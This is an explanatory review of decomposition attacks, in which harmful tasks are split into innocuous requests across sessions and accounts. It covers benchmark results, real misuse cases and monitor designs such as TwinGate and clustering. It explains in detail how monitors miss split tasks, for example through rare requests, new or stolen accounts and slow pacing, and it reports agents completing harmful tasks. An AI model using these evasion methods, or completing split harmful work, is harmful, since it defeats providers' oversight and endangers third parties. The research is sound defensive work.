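An agent can carry out harmful steps itself, whereas someone has to act on a chatbot's answer. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tested this with DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks for agents in a simulated company. The agents had access to databases, shared files, code and messaging, and the tasks included falsifying audit records and stealing data.

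The researchers wrote 101 templates, each a chain of steps in which later steps depend on earlier ones, and used software to turn them into specific tasks. GPT-4o then split the tasks into an average of six requests each. The agent received one request at a time, and its conversation history was cleared between requests. Files and database entries from earlier steps stayed in place, so the agent could continue the work without the task's purpose in its context.

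The table shows how often agents refused the tasks and how often they completed every part. A split task counts as refused if the agent refused any of its requests.

| Agent | Refused: whole | Refused: split | Completed: whole | Completed: split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 | 88.3–96.4% | 5.5–16.6% | at most 2.8% | 42.7–68.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

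GPT-5.6 Sol completed fewer split tasks than the smaller GPT-5 mini, and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer than Claude Haiku 4.5. Across all seven agents, refusals accounted for at most 32.1% of failed split tasks and mistakes caused the rest, so better safety training doesn't seem to be the main reason the larger models did worse. After reading the records, Kothamasu and colleagues blamed overthinking in those two models.

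DecompBench also tested a small Llama model whose refusals had been removed. The model attempted every unsplit task and completed none, which suggests the tasks need a more capable model. But DecompBench didn't test it on the split versions, which have simpler steps. The paper therefore shows that splitting gets past refusals but doesn't measure uplift. It also assumes the attacker can use GPT-4o, itself a capable model with safety training, to split the tasks.

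Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard and Granite Guardian, three guard models, read each request without the rest of its task and labelled 96.5% to 97.3% of the requests as harmless. In a sample of 150 requests, human reviewers agreed with the guard models' labels 95% to 99% of the time. The labels were mostly right for the text the models had, which contained too little evidence of harm.

If a monitor had an independent 3% chance of flagging each request, it would flag at least one request in about 17% of six-request tasks (1 − 0.97⁶ ≈ 0.167). That would be useful only if the guard models flagged ordinary office requests less often.

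The agent's actions probably contain more evidence than the requests. About three quarters of DecompBench's success checks test only for concrete changes, such as a new row in a particular database or an uploaded file. To pass those checks, the agent has to make the harmful change, however vague the user's request was. A monitor that read the agent's commands and their results might detect that change, but Kothamasu and colleagues tested the guard models only on the requests.

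Pramod and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.95 on split tasks for monitors that judge what the agent does. However, all their monitors were poor at timing the first alarm, which should come between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal. Each task took place in a single conversation, so these results may not carry over to tasks split across separate sessions.

### Does separating the sessions make a difference?

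DecompBench changes two things at once. It divides the task into pieces, and it prevents the agent from remembering earlier pieces. *Magnet* separates the two effects by giving nine models the same pieces in three ways:

| How the model received the pieces | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| All in one prompt | 18.7% |
| One at a time in the same conversation | 26.0% |
| Each in a new session | 37.4% |

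Sending the pieces one at a time added about 7 points, and using separate sessions added another 11. Refusals also caused a smaller share of the failures when the sessions were separate, most likely because models sometimes recognise the overall goal when they can see the earlier pieces. A monitor reading the same conversation could do the same. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2026) reports that a monitor judging the accumulated requests stopped 93% of split tasks.

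Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 did not become meaningfully more vulnerable when the pieces arrived separately. The averages come from only two tasks, building a phishing kit and making a petrol bomb, which an expert had divided up in advance. Each average covers 360 runs, but many runs of the same two tasks give little evidence of how the results would change with other tasks.

### What real cases show

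Reports of real misuse show what kinds of traffic a monitor has to deal with, but not how often monitors fail, because nobody can count the operations that went unnoticed. For example, Anthropic has analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but the data includes only accounts that it found through automated safeguards and investigations.

In January 2025, an attacker blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel. One person died and seven were injured. According to press reports that Brown and colleagues cite, the attacker had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition, and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Hunters and sport shooters might ask the same questions, so a per-message monitor would have had little reason to flag any one of them. Even a monitor that linked the questions might have detected only an interest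 in guns and fireworks.

This is weak evidence about decomposition as an attack, though. The reports don't show that the attacker split a task to avoid refusals. A search engine could probably have answered the same questions, so the model may have given the attacker almost no extra help.

Brown and colleagues' other example comes from an OpenAI report of February 2025. People applying for jobs under false identities used language models throughout the recruitment process, including for cover letters and answers to interview questions. An honest applicant could send the same requests. The deception is about who is applying, which a monitor can't determine from one cover letter. A series of letters for applicants with different names and histories would be much better evidence of deception.

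Brown and colleagues describe this as uplift, but nobody measured what the applicants could have done without the guarded model. Many weaker models can write an acceptable cover letter, so the case is better evidence that a monitor needs to link requests than that splitting them gave the applicants a new capability.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the clearest case of deliberate splitting. In September 2025, the company detected a group that it believes was working for the Chinese state. The group had targeted about 30 organisations and broken into a handful of them. Its software divided each attack into technical tasks, such as scanning for weaknesses or testing passwords, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Anthropic says each task looked legitimate on its own.

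But the attackers also claimed to work for cybersecurity firms and told Claude it was helping with defensive tests. Anthropic calls this role-play the key to persuading Claude to take part, so the case can't show how well splitting would have worked on its own. A false explanation also affects a monitor differently from splitting, because it leaves the suspicious content in the request but makes the request look acceptable.

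Anthropic says it eventually detected the operation because the activity was sustained. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, at several per second, which is faster than a person could type them. Volume and timing can therefore expose an operation whose individual requests look legitimate, but an attacker who sent a few requests a day would not have produced the same signal. The report doesn't include how many requests the monitors flagged or how much harm was done before detection.

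Some of the agents' actions in that campaign also looked clearly harmful. In one example, Claude used stolen passwords to enter a database, copied account details, and created a hidden account for later access. Professional security testers sometimes do similar things with permission, so these actions wouldn't prove misuse, but they are much stronger evidence of it than a request to scan a network.

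Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes newer operations that divided labour in the same way. One group in China targeted about fifty organisations. A lead agent split the work among many other agents running in parallel. Saved notes let later sessions resume where earlier ones had stopped. The purpose may have been speed rather than concealment, since companies use teams of agents in the same way for ordinary work.

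Automated splitting may help a monitor. If the lead agent is a guarded model, its session can contain the plan that the other agents' sessions lack, and saved notes can bring earlier context into a new session. In Brown and colleagues' threat model, by contrast, a weak model on the attacker's own computer does the planning, so the provider never sees the plan.

Many attackers don't need to split a task. The security company Cisco Talos collected logs of prompts that attackers had left on their computers. *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026) reports that a simple claim to have permission was enough to make a model comply most of the time. A news report on the same research, *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026), gives more prominence to splitting. The logs come from people careless enough to leave them behind, so more careful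 attackers may split tasks more often.

Two incidents in the Talos logs show other limits of refusals. In one, an attacker switched from a model that refused to an uncensored one, which completed the task. In the other, a model objected to helping someone who ran attacks that flood websites with traffic, but only after the tools were finished. A monitor that recognises the purpose at the last step is also too late, because the person already has everything the earlier steps produced.

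Stolen credentials make it harder for a provider to connect the pieces of a task by account. In another of Anthropic's 2026 cases, an attacker who targeted European political organisations used stolen API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software to the provider. A monitor that grouped requests by key would have mixed the attacker's requests with those of the keys' legitimate owners, and it would have treated requests sent with different stolen keys as coming from different customers.

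## Can monitoring across sessions and accounts connect the pieces?

To connect requests from separate sessions, a provider has to store them, work out which ones belong together, and judge them as a group. The easiest way to group them is by account. Brown and colleagues tested this approach on the split biology questions in their benchmark, assuming the provider can trace all of a person's requests to one account.

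### Remembering one user

A rolling window holds a user's most recent requests, and a language model is used to assess whether together they suggest that the user is working towards something harmful. The model's input length is limited, so Brown and colleagues assume room for about 30 requests. The window worked well when half of an attacker's requests were harmful, but failed when harmful requests were rare, because harmless ones pushed them out. If 1 request in 100 is harmful, a window of 30 contains no harmful request about 74% of the time (0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74).

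The researchers instead keep a buffer of the user's 30 most suspicious requests, however old they are. Llama Guard 3, trained on similar attacks, scores each request as it arrives. A judge model then reads the buffered requests, starting with the most suspicious. If the judge labels the user harmful, the provider refuses everything that user sends afterwards.

In this invented example, a user sends ten requests and the monitor has room for three. Requests 2, 3, 5 and 8 are pieces of one harmful task.

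| Request | Suspicion score | Piece of the task | In the window | In the buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | | | |
| 2 | 0.40 | yes | | yes |
| 3 | 0.10 | yes | | |
| 4 | 0.15 | | | |
| 5 | 0.55 | yes | | yes |
| 6 | 0.10 | | | |
| 7 | 0.20 | | | |
| 8 | 0.35 | yes | yes | yes |
| 9 | 0.10 | | yes | |
| 10 | 0.05 | | yes | |

The buffer ends up with three of the four pieces, and the window has one. Neither contains request 3, which looked no more suspicious than an ordinary request.

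That omission is the buffer's main weakness. The judge can consider requests jointly, but it reads only those selected by their individual scores. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the buffer relies on harmful requests individually looking more harmful than most harmless ones, but splitting a task makes each request look less harmful.

Suppose 4 of a user's 400 requests are harmful. The trained guard model had an AUROC of 0.76 on split requests, so on average about 95 of the 396 harmless requests would score higher than a given harmful one, and the buffer holds only 30 requests. Some harmful pieces would still get in because they look much more suspicious than others. But a piece that scores like any harmless request has only a 7.5% chance of getting in, and once the buffer drops it, it can't be recovered when a later request reveals its purpose.

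### How much the buffer helps

The gain depended on the judge. With the trained Llama Guard 3, AUROC rose only from 0.76 for single requests to 0.79 for users. With Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model, it rose from 0.71 to 0.86. Brown and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model's greater ability to learn from its context. The two figures in each pair measure different tasks, ranking requests and ranking users. Llama Guard 3's improvement of 0.03 is disappointing because a user offers up to 30 pieces of evidence instead of one.

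The users were also artificial. For each test, the researchers drew between 10 and 400 benchmark requests, and each request from a harmful user had a fixed probability of being harmful. A real biologist's questions would be more closely related than a random sample, which could make an innocent user look more like someone pursuing a plan.

False alarms rose considerably for every classifier when harmful requests made up a small share of the attacker's traffic. The table shows the percentage of alarms that were wrong when the monitor caught 90% of harmful cases. (The paper calls this a false-positive rate, but the figures are the share of alarms that are wrong.)

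| Share of requests that are harmful | Judging each request | Judging the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 84.4% | 81.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 98.5% | 87.0% |
| 1 in 400 | 99.6% | 81.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.7% | 86.1% |
| 1 in 4,000 | about 100% | 82.6% |

The last row casts doubt on Brown and colleagues' conclusion that the buffer keeps working even when harmful requests are very rare. Someone who sends 400 requests, each with a 1 in 4,000 chance of being harmful, has a 90% chance of sending no harmful requests. Unless these tests used much longer histories, a monitor could catch 90% of such users only by flagging nearly everyone. The share of alarms that are wrong would then be the share of harmless users in the test, which would explain why it barely changes from row to row.

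### Grouping requests without accounts

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor designed to recognise pieces of the same harmful task without account information. It receives only the text of requests, with all users' traffic mixed into one stream. The pieces may look unrelated. For example, programmers routinely ask for scripts that go through folders and ask questions about encryption, but ransomware needs both to go through folders and to encrypt files.

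TwinGate uses two encoders, small models that turn a text into an embedding. The first is an ordinary encoder, which groups texts by meaning. Sun and colleagues trained the second to place pieces of the same harmful task close together even when their meanings differ. When a request arrives, the system takes these steps:

1. It compares the request with all stored requests using the ordinary encoder. If one is nearly identical, the new request gets the same decision as the old one.
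2. Otherwise, it makes the comparison again using the trained encoder. If any stored request is similar enough, it blocks the new one.
3. If there is no match, it allows the request.

It then stores both embeddings and the decision. The first step protects popular harmless questions, which the trained encoder might otherwise mistake for pieces of one task. The opening piece of a new task normally gets through because it has nothing to match.

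The training takes one harmful piece at a time and compares it with the other requests in a batch. For each other piece p of the same task, the loss is

loss = −log [exp(sₚ ÷ τ) ÷ Σ exp(sⱼ ÷ τ)]

Here sₚ is the similarity between the two pieces, the sum runs over all the other requests in the batch, and τ controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. Suppose τ is 0.1 and the first piece is compared with two requests, the other piece, with a similarity of 0.2, and a harmless request, with a similarity of 0.6. The loss is about 4.0. If training changes the similarities to 0.8 and 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.001.

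The training uses harmless requests only to push harmful ones away. It does not pull harmless requests towards one another, and a version that did performed far worse. Sun and colleagues also included the complete harmful request in each training group, which gave dissimilar pieces a common point to cluster around. The test did not include the complete requests.

The dataset has 3.62 million requests, including about 604,000 unrelated harmless requests and the pieces of about 250,000 harmless tasks and 8,681 harmful ones. The same three language models split both kinds of task, which makes it harder for the encoder to recognise harm from writing style. A tenth of the tasks were set aside for testing.

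TwinGate blocked at least one piece of 77% of the harmful tasks while blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. A language model that read a fixed window of recent requests had similar recall but flagged more than 10% of harmless requests. TwinGate's first block came at piece 2.65 on average, after the attacker had received one or two answers. Requiring two matching requests instead of one cut recall to 73%, and requiring three cut it to 51%.

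Blocking one piece doesn't necessarily stop the task, since the attacker can try again. Sun and colleagues tested this with an automated attacker, which succeeded 99% of the time without TwinGate and 9% with it. Attackers that knew the system and tried to avoid it succeeded at most 18% of the time. Failed attempts helped the monitor, because it stored each one and could match later pieces to it.

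Although a rate of 0.2% is low, it would mean about three harmless requests blocked every second at TwinGate's top speed of about 1,700 requests a second. The harmless requests in the test were also fairly easy to classify, because they came from general collections and the researchers had removed any that a guard model flagged. The harmful tasks came from collections of harmful requests, so TwinGate may have gained some of its accuracy by recognising subjects that are common in such collections.

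### Looking for clusters across accounts

The monitor in *Stateful Online Monitoring*, a later paper by Brown and colleagues, also compares requests from different users, but a language model makes the final decision. A standard monitor first scores each request. The system then converts the request and its context into an embedding and assigns it to the nearest cluster of earlier activity, or starts a new cluster if none is close. Comparing a request with cluster averages takes much less computation than comparing it with every stored conversation.

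Each cluster keeps its most suspicious entries. If the new request has a high score, or if several moderately suspicious entries have a high enough combined score, a language model reads the evidence from different accounts together. This happens so rarely that about 99% of requests have almost no extra delay.

To test the monitor, the researchers had a weaker model plan hard cybersecurity tasks and assign the steps to different GPT-5.2 agents. The weaker model solved none of the tasks on its own, but 37% to 40% with the agents. At modest false-positive rates, a standard monitor caught these attacks about a fifth as often as attacks split up within one conversation.

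The researchers then hid the attacks in simulated traffic. An attack counts as caught if the monitor refuses any of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |

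Clustering helped in both conditions, but it also refused about 400 of the 27,200 harmless conversations in a typical run of the larger test. On a real service, misuse probably occurs in far fewer than 1 in 100 conversations, and Brown and colleagues report that clustering's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. Most of the harmless conversations involved general coding and web tasks, so the test provides little evidence about false alarms among security professionals.

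Six people with full access to the monitor's scores and clusters then attacked it for two months, using 1,159 user IDs. They found that pieces of one attack could end up in neighbouring clusters, and that ambiguous requests could stay in a cluster too long and cause false alarms. The researchers changed the design so that a request could belong to several clusters and duplicates no longer counted.

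The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people reused variants of the same attack under different IDs. It flagged the attacks more often when it had more related activity from other sessions. But like the buffer, it needs several entries that look somewhat suspicious by themselves before it examines a cluster.

### One person or several strangers?

Two requests that together complete a harmful task may come from one person with two accounts or from two people who have never met. If the text, timing and account details are identical, no monitor can distinguish the two cases. Sun and colleagues prove this in their paper on unlinkable identities, which has the same lead author as *TwinGate*. The result also covers anything a monitor could calculate from the requests, such as activations or draft replies, so better analysis can show what each answer contributes to the task but not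 who will combine the answers.

Blocking the pieces then has a cost that no monitor can avoid. Suppose that ten ordinary users ask for the least common piece of a harmful task, and nothing distinguishes their requests from the attacker's. A monitor can stop the task for certain only by blocking all ten. If it tosses a coin to decide whether to block that piece for everyone, it stops half of the attacks and blocks five harmless requests on average. In general, for an attacker with one try at each piece,

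lowest possible attack success rate = 1 − B ÷ D

where D is the number of harmless requests for the least common piece and B is the average number of them that the monitor blocks.

To illustrate the problem, Sun and colleagues gave a monitor perfect information about which piece each request supplied, then changed the information it had about the users.

| How the monitor combines requests | Attacks that succeed | Harmless requests for the same pieces blocked |
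|---|---|---|
| One record for all users | 0% | 22.3% |
| A separate record for each account, with attackers using new accounts | 100% | 0% |
| A record for each person who combines the answers | 0% | 0% |

Only the last version works, and it needs information that a provider doesn't have.

Account history can still help. If ordinary users make these requests from established accounts and attackers use new ones, a new account is evidence of an attack. In one simulation, a rule that used this evidence stopped every attack while blocking about 0.8% of harmless requests for the same pieces. When everyone used new accounts, the share of harmless requests blocked rose to 17.5%. The advantage also shrank with repeated tries. Even when ordinary users had established accounts and attackers had new ones, 37% of attacks succeeded with two tries at each piece, and 92% succeeded with sixteen.

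Existing monitors did much worse than the ideal ones. Sun and colleagues allowed each monitor to block at most 1% of harmless requests for the same pieces and 0.5% of unrelated requests. On the main test, the best monitor within both limits let 97.6% of attacks succeed. TwinGate blocked nothing at its chosen setting, and the settings that met only the 1% limit blocked 43% to 63% of unrelated requests. These results are much worse than TwinGate's original ones, which supports the suspicion that the original harmless requests were too easy.

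Even if requests were grouped correctly, a monitor could still misjudge whether together they complete a harmful task. When the researchers gave a language model a small set of requests and asked it to make this judgment, its AUROC was 0.758. To catch every set that completed a harmful task, it also had to flag 48.3% of the sets that didn't.

The new test is deliberately hard. It includes only tasks whose pieces all pass when judged alone, and every piece has at least ten harmless counterparts. But on a real service, some pieces may be so unusual that few other people ask for them. The adapted version of the clustering monitor also gave nearly every request the same score, so its failure is weak evidence about the original. The proof applies only if attackers leave no trace that connects their accounts, which is difficult in practice.

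### How providers link accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes such traces. The company accuses three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on them. The average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account. Anthropic connected the accounts through network addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Many of the prompts would have looked ordinary on their own, but variations of them arrived tens of thousands of times.

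Copying a model's abilities takes an enormous number of replies, so it leaves patterns that a harmful task split into six pieces would not. Even so, bans didn't end the copying, because new accounts replaced the banned ones. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic is describing its competitors here, and it doesn't report how many innocent accounts its methods flagged.

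A single person can also evade a ban. In June 2025, OpenAI banned the account of someone who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, the following February. According to *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*, the company had systems to stop banned users from returning, but it found a second account only after police published the attacker's name. OpenAI promised to improve those systems. It also said that what it could see at the time of the ban hadn't revealed credible and imminent planning, so linking the accounts might not have prevented the attack.

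Account information can also change the meaning of a harmless-looking request. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes one user asking who funded a social media account critical of the Chinese government, and another asking who had organised a petition in Mongolia. The models returned only public information, which a journalist might legitimately want. OpenAI banned the users because they appeared to be linked to Chinese government entities and to be profiling people.

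Identity checks make it harder to open many accounts. Since April 2025, OpenAI has required organisations to verify an official ID before using some advanced models, and each ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days, according to Wallstreetcn's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？* (2026). OpenAI says on its help pages that it may deactivate a user's account if they don't complete a required check. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that users may have to show a government ID and take a live selfie to use certain capabilities, or as part of routine checks.

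In their benchmark paper, Brown and colleagues argue that checks like these would make user-level monitors more useful, because replacing an account would cost more and might itself look unusual. But an ID check identifies the person who opens an account, who may not be the person using it. It wouldn't have exposed the attacker who used stolen API keys in Anthropic's 2026 case. It also doesn't identify the individual customers of a business that sends all its traffic through one account.

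### Pieces that other companies or no one can see

Even if one company could identify every user perfectly, it would miss any pieces a person sent to other providers. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities, and partners' observations helped it identify some of the copying campaigns. The Hacker News (2026) notes that Google had reported similar activity weeks earlier. Shared network addresses or payment details can reveal an organised operation. But reassembling one person's task would require the companies to compare the content of conversations, which is much more intrusive.

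No provider can see the pieces of a task that a person gives to a model running on their own computer. As local models improve, they can handle more of the task, leaving fewer requests for a provider's monitor to connect. The remaining requests are likely to be the hardest and most specialised. If fewer ordinary users make such requests, each one would be stronger evidence of misuse, which would partly make up for the missing requests.

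### The privacy objection

A monitor that connects requests has to store what people asked, and nearly all of those people are innocent. Users ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and violent partners. Storing requests for longer can help the monitor connect pieces sent further apart, but it also leaves more data that a thief could steal or a court could demand. Identity checks add to the privacy risk by attaching a name and face to the account. Anthropic says it doesn't share identity data outside the verification process except where the law requires it.

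The checks can also exclude people for reasons unrelated to misuse. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reports that Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, said they lost their accounts after verifying their identity. Anthropic hasn't confirmed that nationality was the reason.

Monitoring across users can also be unfair. TwinGate can block someone's harmless question because a stranger asked a related one earlier. The person has no way to know this, and their own history wouldn't show why the system blocked the question.

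One reply is that providers can limit the checks to a few people. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson saying the new policy concerns a small group of flagged users, who can verify their identity and appeal instead of losing their accounts outright. The help page describes broader uses, including routine checks. A narrow policy is easier to defend on privacy grounds, but it does little to connect accounts that no monitor has flagged.

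Providers can also limit who holds the data and for how long. Persona, an outside company, stores the ID images for Anthropic, which can view them when it reviews an appeal but doesn't keep copies. Anthropic says it sets limits on how long Persona can keep the data and doesn't train models on it. SC Media notes that users have criticised Persona's own retention policies. These rules cover passports and selfies but don't protect the stored conversations that a monitor needs.

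Sun and colleagues also tested TwinGate on conversations with a smaller memory, in which it merged similar old requests. Its accuracy held up when the memory had room for a quarter of the test traffic, even with the pieces of each task spread as far apart as possible. Accuracy declined noticeably at 15% and severely at 10%. On a live service, requests keep arriving, so a fixed memory covers a shrinking share of them. One of the graphics processors in the study could hold about 6 million requests, less than an hour of traffic at the system's top speed. Storing embeddings instead of text only partly protects users' privacy, because software can sometimes reconstruct a short text from its embedding.

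Providers can also study groups of users instead of individuals. Anthropic's Clio, which the company described in 2024, summarises and clusters conversations so that analysts can find coordinated abuse without reading everyone's messages. Brown and colleagues point out in their benchmark paper that Anthropic hasn't published figures on how well Clio detects such abuse. Clio protects privacy partly by hiding clusters with too few users. This still allows a search for thousands of fraudulent accounts, but it would hide a task that one person had split into six requests.

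Sun and colleagues suggest privacy-preserving credentials, among other measures. Suitably designed credentials could let a trusted organisation confirm that someone is a real person with no other account at the provider, without revealing their name. The provider could then connect that person's requests under a pseudonym. It would not have to handle passports, and extra accounts would be harder to obtain. But the provider would still hold a long record of one person's questions, which might reveal who that person is.
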